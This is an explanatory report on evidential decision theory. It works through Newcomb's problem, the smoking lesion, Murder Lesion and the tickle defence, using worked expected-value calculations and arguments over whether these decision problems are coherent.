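# Evidential decision theory and whether the decision problems set for it are coherent

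## What evidential decision theory computes, and the problem it was built for

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is a theory of rational choice that tells an agent to choose the act whose performance would be the best news. For each act, the agent supposes that it will perform that act, works out how well it would then expect things to go, and picks the act with the highest expectation. Its main rival, causal decision theory (CDT), ranks acts by what they would cause. In ordinary life the two theories nearly always agree, because an act is usually evidence for just the outcomes it helps to cause. They disagree in a few mostly invented cases, above all Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion, and philosophers have largely used these cases to argue for and against EDT. Each case stipulates facts about the agent. If those facts cannot all be true together, or if no agent that follows EDT could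 believe them or be in that situation, then EDT's answer is much weaker evidence for or against the theory than either side has supposed.

### Savage's table and the student who did not study

Decision theorists usually start from a table. The rows are the acts open to the agent, the columns are states of the world, and each cell holds the outcome of that act in that state. The layout has been standard since the statistician L. J. Savage's work of 1954, as the philosopher Johanna Thoma notes. In Savage's theory an act is simply a function from states to outcomes, and the states are, in the description given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, features of the world that the agent has no control over. The agent has a probability P(S) for each state and a utility u, a number for how much it values the result, for each outcome. The expected utility of an act is the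 average of these utilities, weighted by the probabilities:

U(A) = Σ P(S) · u(outcome of A in S)

The same probabilities apply to every row, so if one act has a better outcome than another in every column, it has the higher expected utility whatever the probabilities are. Titelbaum, in *Decision Theory*, calls this the dominance principle, and it seems about as safe as any principle of choice.

Now take a student who wonders whether to study for an exam. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a textbook chapter, gives her these utilities:

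| | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 1 | −8 |
| Does not study | 5 | −2 |

Not studying leaves the student better off by 4 if she is going to pass and by 6 if she is going to fail, so she decides not to study. Her reasoning is flawed because studying makes her more likely to pass, which the table leaves out. Savage saw this danger and required that the states be independent of the acts. By that requirement, her table is illegitimate, and she should replace its columns with states on which her choice has no bearing.

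Sometimes she can use independent columns, such as ones that say how she would do with work and without it. But independent columns can be hard to find. Suppose somebody offers her a choice between £10 for sure and a coin toss for £20 or nothing, and will toss the coin only if she turns down the £10. "Heads" and "tails" then don't cover all the possibilities, and it is hard to say what should replace them.

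A second difficulty, from which the whole later dispute grows, is that "independent" has at least three meanings. Two propositions are logically independent if every combination of their truth and falsity is possible. A state is probabilistically independent of an act if the agent's probability for the state is the same whether or not it supposes that it performs the act. A state is causally independent of an act if the act has no influence on it. Passing is logically independent of studying, since idle students do sometimes pass, but it is neither probabilistically nor causally independent of studying. The student's blunder therefore shows that logical independence is too weak, but not which of the other two we should require, since both are absent in this case.

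### Jeffrey's repair

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey published his answer in 1965 in *The Logic of Decision*, whose first chapter has a section called "Dominance, and a Fallacy". He dropped the requirement that states be independent of acts and changed the formula so that it works without that requirement.

His first change was to the materials. Savage kept acts, states and outcomes apart as three kinds of thing. Jeffrey, as the encyclopedia entry *Jeffrey, Richard Carl* explains, worked with a single stock of propositions and left it to each application to say which of them describe acts and which describe states. To act is to make a proposition true. His second change was to the weights. In place of the plain probability of each state he put its probability conditional on the act:

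V(A) = Σ P(S | A) · u(A & S)

Here P(S | A) is the probability of S given A, which is P(A & S) divided by P(A). (This is undefined if the agent is certain not to perform A, a problem discussed later.) Under EDT, the agent should choose the act with the highest V.

Suppose the student is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she does not. Then studying is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying is worth 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study. She is using the same table that misled her before, but she now weights the outcomes of each option by how likely she thinks they are if she chooses that option.

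Jeffrey's own example was a nation deciding whether to arm itself with nuclear weapons, expecting its rival to follow its lead. In Titelbaum's version, war is worth −100 if both are armed and −50 if neither is, while peace is worth 0 and 50 respectively. Disarming dominates because it is better whether or not there is war. But a believer in deterrence thinks war is only 10% likely between armed nations and 80% likely between disarmed ones, so arming has an expected value of −10 and disarming −30. Those probabilities can be doubted, but the argument ought to be about them, and dominance reasoning would settle it without considering them.

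The new formula also avoids a weakness of Savage's, which depends heavily on choosing suitable states. It gives the same V(A) for any set of mutually exclusive and jointly exhaustive states, as long as each state together with the act settles everything the agent cares about. The agent can even use the outcomes themselves as the states. This solves the problem of the untossed coin, because the agent can value the gamble at half the value of £20 plus half the value of nothing without having to say how the coin would have landed.

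The formula does not require A to be an act. Jeffrey points out in *Decision*, a later restatement of the theory, that you can prefer a sunny day tomorrow to a rainy one while knowing you can't affect the weather. V measures that preference in the same way as a preference between acts, which is why people call V "news value". This feature also divides opinion. People who, like Bertrand Russell, regard causation as a confused notion count it as a gain that the formula doesn't use it. Others think that choosing differs in kind from hoping for sunshine, and suspect that the theory has left out the most important part of choice.

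### Newcomb's problem

Jeffrey built his theory for cases like the student's, in which dominance reasoning ignores the effect of an act on a state, and not for Newcomb's problem, which later made the theory controversial. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem in 1960, but it did not appear in print until Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Schmidtz and Wright (2008) write in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* that Jeffrey had shown that one cannot always assume that a dominant act is the right choice, and that four years later Nozick found reason to say the same of an act with the highest expected utility.

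The agent faces two boxes, a transparent one containing $1,000 and an opaque one containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already forecast the choice and has put the million in the opaque box only if it forecast that the agent would take that box alone. The agent knows all this, cares only about money, and values each dollar equally. Nozick described the agent as having enormous confidence in the predictor. In this version, the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever act the agent chooses.

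| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

For EDT the weights differ between the rows. The probability that the million is there is 0.99 if the agent takes one box and 0.01 if it takes both.

V(one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

V(both) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

Under EDT, the agent should take one box, which has a far higher V than taking both. With these prizes, one box has the higher V as long as the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%. Yet taking both boxes yields $1,000 more in each column, so it is the dominant choice.

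This case differs from the student's, though EDT might so far seem to correct the same mistake in both. Studying helps the student to pass, but leaving $1,000 on the table does nothing to fill a box that the predictor has already filled or left empty.

Schmidtz and Wright redraw the problem with the columns "the predictor is correct" and "the predictor is mistaken". Neither act now dominates. The one-boxer gets a million in the first column and nothing in the second, while the two-boxer gets $1,000 in the first and $1,001,000 in the second. If the columns have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, even Savage's formula yields 990,000 for one-boxing and 11,000 for two-boxing. The same formula thus gives the higher value to two-boxing on one drawing and to one-boxing on the other, so we have to ask which drawing's columns are independent of the act. "Correct" and "mistaken" are probabilistically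 independent of it, because the predictor is right 99% of the time whatever the agent does. They are not causally independent, because the prediction has already been made and taking the second box would turn a correct prediction of one-boxing into a mistaken one. The columns that describe the contents of the box are causally independent of the act but not probabilistically independent. As *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* observes, each party can therefore accuse the other of the student's error, and each is right by its own standard of independence.

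### The causal formula

In May 1972 the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who had just come across Nozick's puzzle, wrote to his colleague David Lewis with a proposal, later printed as Stalnaker's *Letter to David Lewis* (1980). He suggested weighting each outcome by the probability of a conditional, "if I were to do A, S would come about", in place of the conditional probability of S given A. An act may be excellent evidence for some happy state to which it contributes nothing, and only "an ostrich", he wrote, would count that as a reason for performing it. Allan Gibbard and William Harper worked the idea out in 1978 and distinguished causal from evidential decision theory. Other versions followed. Lewis's, from 1981, is the handiest here:

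U(A) = Σ P(K) · u(A & K)

Each K is what Lewis called a dependency hypothesis, a complete account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on its present act. The weights P(K) are the same for every act, so this is in effect Savage's formula with states defined to be causally independent of the act. The versions of causal decision theory can disagree in odd cases, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* they make the same recommendations in cases such as Newcomb's problem.

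Let m be the agent's probability that the million is already in the opaque box. Under CDT, taking only that box is worth 1,000,000m and taking both is worth 1,000,000m + 1,000, so the agent should take both whatever the value of m.

More than fifty years of argument have produced no agreement. One-boxers cite the winnings. With a 99% accurate predictor, a hundred people who take one box win about $99 million in total, while a hundred who take both win about $1.1 million. Two-boxers answer that business-class passengers are also richer than economy passengers, but upgrading doesn't make anyone rich. On this view, one-boxers were usually offered more money, and each gave up $1,000 by not taking the second box. Two-boxers also imagine a well-meaning friend who can see into the opaque box. Whether she sees a million dollars or nothing, she would advise the agent to take both boxes. The agent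 therefore knows what a fully informed adviser would recommend and, under EDT, does the opposite.

An EDT agent will also pay to stay ignorant, an oddity the textbook traces to Brian Skyrms. Suppose the predictor threatens to reveal the contents of the opaque box unless the agent hands over $100,000. Once the agent sees the contents, its choice is no longer evidence about them, so it will take both boxes. The agent can foresee this, and its taking both is evidence that the opaque box is empty, so refusing to pay has an expected value of $11,000. Paying and then taking only the opaque box has an expected value of $890,000, so the agent pays.

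Causal theorists say that one-boxers end up richer because the problem rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares, who reject both EDT and CDT, concede in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) that one can always construct a problem that does this. For example, a predictor could enrich everyone who follows the rule "do whatever comes first in the alphabet". They deny that Newcomb's problem is of this kind, since its predictor pays according to the act it forecasts, regardless of how the agent arrives at that act. This reply seems right, but it would not satisfy someone who holds that the contents of the box are part of the agent's circumstances and no credit to its choice.

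### The smoking lesion

In the late 1950s the statistician R. A. Fisher urged people to take seriously the hypothesis that a gene both inclines its bearers to smoke and gives them cancer, in which case smoking itself would be harmless. Tobacco companies promoted the same idea. The hypothesis was wrong about tobacco, but philosophers have long used it as an example. In their version the common cause is now usually a lesion, a detail that Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Skyrms.

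The numbers used from here on are as follows. Half the population has the lesion. Of those who have it, 80% smoke; of those who do not, 20% smoke. Everyone with the lesion gets cancer, and nobody else does. Smoking adds 10 to an agent's utility and cancer takes away 100. The agent cannot tell whether it has the lesion. In a population of a thousand:

| | Smoke | Abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Lesion, and so cancer | 400 | 100 |
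| No lesion, no cancer | 100 | 400 |

The lesion is present in 400 of the 500 smokers and 100 of the 500 abstainers, so the probability of cancer is 0.8 given smoking and 0.2 given abstaining.

V(smoke) = 0.8 × (10 − 100) + 0.2 × 10 = −70

V(abstain) = 0.2 × (−100) + 0.8 × 0 = −20

EDT tells the agent to abstain. For CDT, let c be the agent's probability of having the lesion. Smoking is worth 10 − 100c and abstaining −100c, a difference of 10 in favour of smoking at every value of c. (At c = 0.5 the two acts come to −40 and −50.)

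This problem has the same structure as Newcomb's, with cancer in place of the empty box. Something the agent cannot now affect settles the large stake, the act is a sign of how it was settled, and the agent decides only whether to accept a small sure benefit. Yet many people who would happily leave the $1,000 behind find it absurd to give up a harmless pleasure to avoid a symptom. Abstaining spares the agent some bad news but does not make it healthier. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the agent we would expect to do best over both problems takes one box and smokes, a combination that neither formula above recommends. The lesion problem is therefore the standard objection to EDT, while Newcomb's problem is the best example in its favour. EDT would benefit if the lesion problem turned out to be flawed. A flaw in Newcomb's problem would weaken the case for EDT somewhat, but it would also deprive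 two-boxers of their favourite example.

The table in the lesion calculation gives frequencies in a population, but the formula requires the agent's own probabilities. To use the frequencies as its probabilities, the agent has to regard itself as a random member of that population, about whom it knows nothing relevant except whether this person smokes. It is at least questionable whether an agent can think of itself like that while it is deciding and is aware of its desires and its way of deciding.

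### What a story stipulates, and how it can fail

The encyclopedia entry *Decision Theory* lists four conditions for a well-formed decision problem. The value of a consequence must not vary with the act or state that produced it; each consequence must be detailed enough to settle everything the agent cares about; acts and states must matter only through their consequences; and the agent must not believe that it can causally influence the state. If we take the contents of the box and the presence of the lesion as the states, both standard cases satisfy all four. However, these conditions apply to the decision table, while the complaints that concern us are about the story that accompanies it.

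A problem statement, meaning the whole story, fixes or ought to fix five things:

1. The options, such as one box or both.
2. The payoffs.
3. What the agent believes, including how probable each state is given each act.
4. The causal history: how the million got into the box, or how the lesion leads to smoking and to cancer.
5. The agent's decision rule, that is, the procedure that takes its beliefs, preferences and options and returns an act.

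Authors seldom write the fifth item down. They describe "an agent", or "you", and ask what EDT and CDT would each have this person do, which assumes that the rule can change while the rest of the problem stays the same. In many problems it can. For example, the chance of rain doesn't depend on whether the person with the umbrella follows CDT. But a predictor's record and a population's smoking habits depend partly on how people choose, so they may change if the rule does.

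Critics use several words for a defective decision problem. Jeffrey himself came to think that Newcomb problems "seem ill posed as decision problems", and in the same pages he considers excluding them as bogus. These words cover different faults, which call for different remedies. The classification into four kinds below is original to this report.

A problem statement is *underspecified* if it leaves out a fact on which the answer depends, and adding a clause that states the fact fixes this. For example, if a story states that smokers get cancer more often but not why, EDT can still give an answer because it uses only the correlation, while CDT can't until the causes are specified. The predictor's accuracy can be underspecified as well. Schmidtz and Wright report Isaac Levi's observation that "right 90 percent of the time" most naturally describes how often people act as predicted, which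 does not determine how probable each prediction is given each act. The version above therefore includes the phrase "whichever act the agent chooses".

A *contradictory* statement has clauses that cannot all be true together, whoever the agent is. Suppose half the population has the lesion, and 80% of carriers and 20% of everyone else smoke. Then half the population smokes. Adding that 70% of the population smokes would make the statement contradictory. No possible situation could fit the description, so a decision rule's advice about it could not count for or against the rule.

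The next fault is that a statement can be *self-undermining*, meaning that its clauses are consistent with one another, but an agent who accepts them all and knows its own decision rule can infer that one of them is false. For example, an EDT agent in Newcomb's problem might be told that half of the agents who share its rule, beliefs and preferences take one box and half take both. It can work out that they all take one box, and so conclude that what it was told is false. Some critics reject the lesion statistics for a similar reason.

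Finally, a situation may be *impossible to enter* for agents with a certain rule. Suppose both boxes are transparent and an infallible predictor puts in the million only for people who would leave the $1,000 behind if they saw the million. An agent that follows a rule of taking both boxes will never see the million. It could perhaps falsely believe that it did, and one can still ask what its rule would recommend. But no such agent ever gains or loses money from the answer, whereas an agent with a different rule may face the same boxes and leave with the million.

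## The smoking lesion and statistics that the agent's own rule contradicts

In the smoking lesion, 80% of people with the lesion smoke, compared with 20% of everyone else. People choose by some decision rule, so we can ask which rules could produce these figures. The decision theorist Abram Demski argues in *Smoking Lesion Steelman* (2017) that a population of EDT agents could not produce them, and calls the problem "ill-posed". The problem assumes that carriers are more likely to smoke, but carriers who follow EDT and believe the story have no inclination to smoke.

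Suppose all thousand people in the population follow EDT, have the preferences in the story and believe the statistics. Each of them values smoking at −70 and abstaining at −20, so they all abstain. Because everyone acts on the statistics, none of the 500 carriers smokes. The statistics are therefore false, since they put the number of carriers who smoke at 400.

The usual story includes no assumption about which decision rule the population follows. If an author adds that everyone follows EDT and believes the story, the problem statement becomes contradictory. Without that addition, it undermines itself only for an EDT agent that thinks other people are like itself. An agent that thinks the others smoke out of habit can believe the statistics. Demski's argument therefore needs a premise about the population, and that is the obvious premise to challenge.

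### EDT agents with accurate beliefs

These agents should believe that abstaining is worth −50 rather than −20, because half of the abstainers have the lesion. But nobody smokes, so the lesion has no frequency among smokers. The agents could go on believing that it is 80%, which keeps the value of smoking at −70, and nothing they observed would correct them. Any figure above 60% would also keep them abstaining.

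A common way to deal with acts that nobody performs is to suppose that people occasionally do something other than what they intended. Demski does this in his own repaired version of the case, and observes that if everyone abstained apart from such errors, smoking would be no evidence of anything. The same is true here, provided that people with and without the lesion err equally often. With an error rate of 1%:

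| | Smoke | Abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Lesion | 5 | 495 |
| No lesion | 5 | 495 |

Half of the smokers have the lesion, and so do half of the abstainers.

V(smoke) = 0.5 × (10 − 100) + 0.5 × 10 = −40

V(abstain) = 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 0 = −50

So EDT agents with accurate beliefs decide to smoke. Their decision changes the table, so that 495 people in each group now smoke and 5 abstain by mistake. This outcome is stable. The probability of the lesion is still one half whether a person smokes or abstains, and the values are still −40 for smoking and −50 for abstaining, so nobody has a reason to change. The stated statistics are false here too, because 99% of both groups smoke.

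More generally, the difference between the two values is

V(smoke) − V(abstain) = 10 − 100 × [P(lesion | smoke) − P(lesion | abstain)]

EDT recommends abstaining only if the difference in the square brackets is more than 0.1. The difference is 0.6 in the original story, but 0 among agents with the same rule, beliefs, preferences and error rate, however many of them smoke.

CDT agents also make the statistics false. Smoking is better by 10 however likely they are to have the lesion, so they all smoke. Any rule that returns a single act for given beliefs, preferences and options has this effect. For 80% of carriers and 20% of non-carriers to smoke, people must differ in their beliefs or preferences, in their rules, or in how reliably they carry out their decisions. Believing the false statistics does not harm a CDT agent, because it would smoke either way. An EDT agent abstains if it believes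 them but smokes if it has the accurate figures, so the standard objection to EDT relies on the choice of a misinformed agent.

### Whether the agent belongs to the population

A critic of EDT can reply that the statistics are about other people. Only 100 of the thousand might follow EDT, 50 with the lesion and 50 without. The other 900 act from habit, and 350 of the 450 carriers among them smoke, as do 50 of the 450 non-carriers. If all 100 EDT agents smoke, the totals are 400 carriers and 100 non-carriers, as in the original table. An EDT agent can then believe every statistic and know its own rule without inferring that anything is false.

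This makes the story coherent, but it doesn't bring back the objection. Among the 100 people who decide as the agent does, half have the lesion and, with equal errors, smoking is not evidence of it. If the agent uses the frequencies for that group, it values smoking at −40 and abstaining at −50. To get the advice to abstain, it has to use the frequencies for the whole population. Statisticians call this a reference-class problem. One person belongs to many classes with different frequencies, and has to decide which frequency to adopt as a probability.

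The agent has reason to think it is unlike the average smoker, because it knows how it is making this decision. It must think so if it expects −40 from smoking, since the average smoker ends up with −70 and the average abstainer with −20. The case for using the whole population's statistics is that nothing in the story sets the agent apart, but EDT's probabilities are conditional on everything the agent knows as well as on the act. In a discussion of *What's Wrong with Evidential Decision Theory?*, an online defence of EDT, commenters consider a doctor who gives a drug mainly to very sick patients. People who take the drug may die more often than people who don't, but a doctor who follows EDT and has examined the patient will compare the death rates with and without the drug among patients in the same condition.

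The defence applies the idea to the lesion by separating the news that one doesn't smoke from the news that one has decided not to smoke in order to avoid cancer. A farmer knows that wet grass is a sign of rain and that sprinklers make grass wet, but turning on the sprinklers is no sign of rain. Similarly, learning that a die landed on an even number raises the probability of a four from 1/6 to 1/3, and two is an even number, but learning that it landed on two rules out a four. So abstaining may be good news in general without being news when it is done for fear of cancer.

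One participant in the discussion *On the Smoking Lesion, P(Cancer|Smoking) != P(Cancer), by hypothesis* objects that the agent can only smoke or not smoke, so abstaining to avoid cancer is not a different act from abstaining for some other reason. This is right about the options, but EDT does not need a third one. The agent compares the same two acts and treats its reasons as part of what it already knows. The defence does go too far in holding that, by the premise of the case, abstaining for fear of cancer is no evidence about whether the agent will get cancer. That follows if the lesion works by making people enjoy smoking. If the story gives only the correlation, the problem is underspecified, because the correlation may or may not persist among people who reason about cancer.

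Some philosophers state the case without population statistics. In Schwarz's version in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, you are convinced that smoking and cancer are strongly correlated and that a gene variant causes both. Demski's argument is weaker here, since you can be convinced of something false. But you can believe that smokers tend to have the gene without believing that your own smoking, decided on in this way, would be a sign that you have it. EDT recommends abstaining only if you hold the second belief. Huw Price has a parallel case in which a pre-migrainous state causes people both to eat chocolate and to get a migraine. Dohrn, in *Egan and Agents*, assumes that a chocolate lover who refrains has good reason to think he isn't in that state, and notes that Price questions this assumption.

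A critic may stipulate that the agent is convinced that, even among people who reason exactly as it does, most of those who smoke have the lesion. This is consistent, but it requires the lesion to have some influence on how such people act.

### A lesion that acts on the choice itself

In Terence Horgan's version, the lesion inclines people to smoke when they face this very problem. If it did so by giving them an urge, the tickle defence might apply: an agent that noticed the urge might learn nothing more from smoking about whether it has the lesion. The problem avoids this defence only if the lesion influences which rule people follow or how well they carry it out.

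Suppose first that the lesion influences which rule an agent follows. Of the 500 carriers, 400 follow CDT and 100 follow EDT, while of the 500 non-carriers, 100 follow CDT and 400 follow EDT. If the CDT agents smoke and the EDT agents abstain, we get the original table exactly. But an EDT agent that knows its own rule already knows that only 100 of the 500 people with that rule have the lesion, so abstaining gives it no further evidence that it lacks the lesion. If EDT agents with and without the lesion are equally likely to smoke by mistake, a fifth of those who smoke have the lesion, as do a fifth of those who abstain.

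V(smoke) = 0.2 × (10 − 100) + 0.8 × 10 = −10

V(abstain) = 0.2 × (−100) + 0.8 × 0 = −20

The EDT agents therefore smoke, everyone else is smoking too, and the statistics are false again.

Now suppose everyone follows EDT and the lesion affects how well people carry out their decisions. Of those who decide to abstain, 4% of carriers and 1% of non-carriers smoke anyway. That makes 20 smokers with the lesion and 5 without. The probability of the lesion is 0.8 given smoking and about 0.49 given abstaining, so smoking is worth −70 and abstaining about −49. These agents have accurate beliefs, they all decide to abstain, and the outcome is stable. The figures of 80% and 20% no longer hold, but carriers still smoke more than other people. When error rates are small, EDT favors abstaining if carriers slip more than about one and a half times as often as non-carriers. The conclusion that well-informed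 EDT agents smoke therefore depends heavily on the assumption of equal error rates. Without it, EDT and CDT can still disagree in a coherent problem.

The problem is odd, however, because every smoker in this population meant to abstain and failed. The agent would be using statistics about accidental smoking to judge deliberate smoking. If its options are *deciding* to smoke and *deciding* to abstain, the lesion is equally likely either way, and EDT recommends deciding to smoke. The objection works only against an agent that treats deciding to smoke and smoking by accident as the same act.

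A commenter on *The smoking lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT* argues that if the lesion affects the ability to reason, the question is "ill defined", because the agent may be unable to carry out some strategies or may succeed only some of the time. That seems too strong, since someone with a 4% chance of failing to abstain can still sensibly ask whether to try.

A critic could also leave out the mechanism and stipulate that the lesion is correlated with whatever conclusion people reach by reasoning carefully about this problem. This is Newcomb's problem with a lesion in place of the predictor. Causal theorists will still say that the agent should smoke, as they would for any problem of this form. Demski points out that the smoking lesion became popular as an argument for CDT because it seemed immune to the reply that one-boxers end up richer. In this version, abstainers end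 up better off than people who reasoned just as carefully and smoked, so anyone who takes one box has the same reason to abstain, and the case adds nothing to the argument for CDT that Newcomb's problem didn't already provide.

### Judging the smokers from outside

Chris Leong proposed in 2020 to distinguish an embedded from an external view of a decision problem. On the embedded view, the agent in the story follows the theory and knows that it does, so it can use the theory both to evaluate acts and as a fact about the world from which to draw conclusions. On the external view, someone outside the story uses the theory to evaluate agents who need not follow it. An agent whose rule always returns one-boxing will never take two boxes, and it is hard to say what it would have won if it had. An outsider avoids this difficulty by comparing agents who take one box with agents who take two.

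Leong grants Demski that the people in the smoking lesion cannot all be EDT agents, and suggests that an outside evaluator can use EDT to assess a mixed population. This is coherent. The evaluator correctly finds an average of −70 for smokers and −20 for abstainers. An insurer who knew only whether an applicant smoked would use the same probabilities and rightly charge smokers more, and nobody would count that as an objection to the insurer's reasoning.

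EDT's critics object to its advice, but the evaluator hasn't given any. Turning the averages into advice for a particular person requires assuming that this person regards themselves as a random member of the population, which is the reference-class question again. If the evaluator instead asks which rule it would be better for everyone to have, half the population has the lesion whichever rule they follow. A population that always smokes averages −40 and one that always abstains averages −50, so the evaluator would prefer a rule that recommends smoking.

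### Murder Lesion

Andy Egan's Murder Lesion (2007) was meant as a counterexample to CDT. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein 2017) uses the numbers from a later discussion by James Joyce. The agent has a gun aimed at a despot and cares only about whether shooting would leave the country better off. Killing him is worth 10, shooting and missing is worth −30 because it would enrage him, and not shooting is worth 0. One person in five has a lesion that makes them bolder but also makes their hands shake. Of those with the lesion, 80% shoot and always miss, while 10% of the others shoot and always hit.

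In a population of a thousand, 160 people with the lesion and 80 without it shoot, so two-thirds of the shooters have the lesion. Under EDT, shooting is worth 2/3 × (−30) + 1/3 × 10, or about −16.7, so the agent should not shoot. A CDT agent that puts its chance of having the lesion at 20% values shooting at 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, so it favours shooting. Egan thought CDT's verdict plainly wrong, since shooting would be a sign that the agent will miss.

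On Joyce's account, a CDT agent keeps deliberating. As it grows more confident that it will shoot, it also grows more confident that it has the lesion, which makes shooting look worse. It settles where the probability of the lesion is 25% and both acts are worth 0. Soares and Levinstein write that CDT agents will shoot with 25% probability however strong the correlation is, but 25% is the probability of the lesion. With the statistics above, the probability of shooting is about 32%. The two probabilities are equal if the correlation is perfect, but not in general.

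The statistics in Murder Lesion have the same problem as those in the smoking lesion. If everyone follows EDT and people shoot only by mistake, with mistakes equally common among those with and without the lesion, a fifth of those who shoot have the lesion. Shooting is then worth 2, so well-informed EDT agents shoot. CDT agents with accurate beliefs also shoot, since in a population of such agents shooting is not evidence of the lesion. If this kind of argument removes the standard counterexample to EDT, it also removes Egan's counterexample to CDT.

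Two philosophers have defended CDT against Egan on other grounds. In *On an alleged counter-example to causal decision theory*, Cantwell (2010) argues that Egan's objection and CDT's verdict rest on descriptions of the situation that are inconsistent with each other. In *Smokers and psychos*, Arif Ahmed argues that if CDT is right about Newcomb's problem, it is right about Egan's cases too.

Demski cites Soares and Levinstein's *Cheating Death in Damascus* for the claim that Murder Lesion is ill-posed for reasons similar to his own, but the paper's claim is narrower. It defends functional decision theory (FDT), under which an agent asks what would happen if its decision rule returned each act. Such a rule is a fixed function, so it returns the same act whenever the probabilities, preferences and causal beliefs are the same. A lesion can't change that, just as it can't change the sum of two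 numbers. The lesion must therefore affect behaviour by some route other than the rule's output, and the story leaves that route "underspecified". The paper expressly exempts a CDT agent who accepts that the lesion acts directly on the act, because such an agent believes that it can intervene on its acts directly. The exemption lets the agent do its calculation, but CDT is also a fixed function, and the exemption doesn't explain why some people who follow CDT shoot and others in the same position don't.

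Soares and Levinstein fill in the missing route by supposing that everyone has one of two hard-wired algorithms. The first shoots automatically with probability y, the second abstains automatically with probability y, and both otherwise do what FDT recommends. People with the lesion have the first algorithm with probability x, and people without the lesion have it with probability 1 − x. FDT's recommendation affects only people who don't act automatically. A fifth of them have the lesion, so shooting is worth 2 to them on average, and FDT recommends it.

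This version does not preserve Joyce's statistics. With y = 0.9 and x = 8/9, 80% of people with the lesion and 10% of the others would shoot if FDT recommended abstaining. But FDT recommends shooting, so another tenth of each group shoots, and the figures rise to 90% and 20%. No other choice of x and y reproduces the statistics, because when FDT recommends shooting, the percentages for the two groups always add up to at least 100, and Joyce's add up to 90.

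A less symmetrical version works. In it, 70% of people with the lesion shoot automatically and 20% abstain automatically, while 90% of people without the lesion abstain automatically. The remaining 10% of each group follow a rule that recommends shooting. So 80% of people with the lesion and 10% of people without it shoot, as Joyce's figures require. But among the people who follow the rule, shooting is no evidence of the lesion, so an EDT agent that knows it follows the rule will shoot.

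## The tickle defence: what an agent learns from its own urges

An older defence of EDT relies on what an agent knows about its own mind rather than on statistics about people who share its rule. Suppose the lesion makes people smoke by giving them an urge. An agent that feels the urge already has evidence that it has the lesion, and smoking adds no further evidence. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023) illustrates this "tickle" defence with an agent who feels a tickle in the left little finger whenever the predictor has filled the opaque box. Once the agent has noticed the tickle, it learns nothing more about the box from its choice.

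### Eells's argument

A convenient tickle is not always available. The philosopher Ellery Eells argued in 1981 and 1982 that a rational agent always has a substitute, namely its knowledge of its own beliefs and desires. Philosophers call a proposition that describes these in full a "metatickle". His argument runs as follows:

1. If an act is correlated with a state that it does not influence, some common cause influences both.
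2. A common cause can make a rational agent perform the act only by giving it beliefs and desires that make the act look best.
3. A rational agent knows what its beliefs and desires are, and accepts step 2.
4. So, given what the agent knows, the act is no further evidence of the common cause, and therefore no evidence of the state.
5. The probability of each state is then the same whichever act the agent supposes it will perform, and EDT agrees with CDT.

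Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, puts the middle of the argument into symbols. Let A be the act, C the common cause and T the metatickle. Step 2 implies that once T is given, the cause makes no difference to the probability of the act:

P(A | T & C) = P(A | T & not-C)

Probabilistic independence is symmetrical, so the act makes no difference to the probability of the cause either. In the lesion story, with the urge as the relevant part of T, this becomes

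P(lesion | urge & smoking) = P(lesion | urge)

The urge screens off smoking from the lesion. The step from the lesion to cancer needs a further assumption, that smoking and cancer are independent once we know whether the lesion is present. This holds trivially here because the lesion determines who gets cancer. Eells initially assumed it for common causes in general. Eells and Sober, in *Common Causes and Decision Theory*, later defended EDT without it, relying on assumptions about rational deliberation instead of causation.

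Suppose 400 of the 500 carriers have the urge, as do 100 of the 500 non-carriers. People with the urge gain 10 from smoking, and people without it dislike smoking and lose 10. Everyone follows EDT, knows whether they have the urge, and 1% of the time does the opposite of what they decided.

An agent with the urge has an 80% chance of having the lesion, whatever it does.

V(smoke) = 0.8 × (10 − 100) + 0.2 × 10 = −70

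V(abstain) = 0.8 × (−100) + 0.2 × 0 = −80

An agent with the urge decides to smoke. An agent without the urge has a 20% chance of having the lesion and values smoking at −30 and abstaining at −20, so it decides to abstain.

| | Smoke | Abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Urge, lesion | 396 | 4 |
| Urge, no lesion | 99 | 1 |
| No urge, lesion | 1 | 99 |
| No urge, no lesion | 4 | 396 |

About 79% of carriers smoke, compared with 21% of non-carriers, which is very close to the original story. EDT agents can therefore produce these statistics, provided that the lesion changes what they want. But among people with the urge, the lesion is equally common in smokers and abstainers, at 80%.

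The calculation that led EDT agents to abstain also valued smoking at −70. For an agent with the urge, the mistake was valuing abstaining at −20. That figure is for abstainers in general, most of whom never had the urge, and abstaining can't make the agent someone who never had it.

Eells had to rule out other ways a common cause might operate. Khan quotes his assumption that the agent regards the cause's influence on its rationality as negligible compared with that of training, genetic make-up and so on. This assumption is partly unnecessary, since an agent that knows which rule it follows can treat the rule as another tickle. Slips in carrying out a decision are a harder problem. *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* (1988) lists among the defence's key ideas that a rational agent's choices need not be perfectly effective. But if people with the lesion slip more often than others, doing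 the opposite of what one decided is evidence of the lesion, even for an agent that knows its own mind perfectly.

### Lewis's reply

David Lewis answered the defence in 1981, in the paper that set out his version of CDT. He conceded that it shows that "a Newcomb problem cannot arise for a fully rational agent", if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought that decision theory should also advise agents who are only partly rational. Such an agent can face a moderate version of Newcomb's problem if something besides its beliefs and desires influences its choices, or if it can't tell before it acts how strong those beliefs and desires are.

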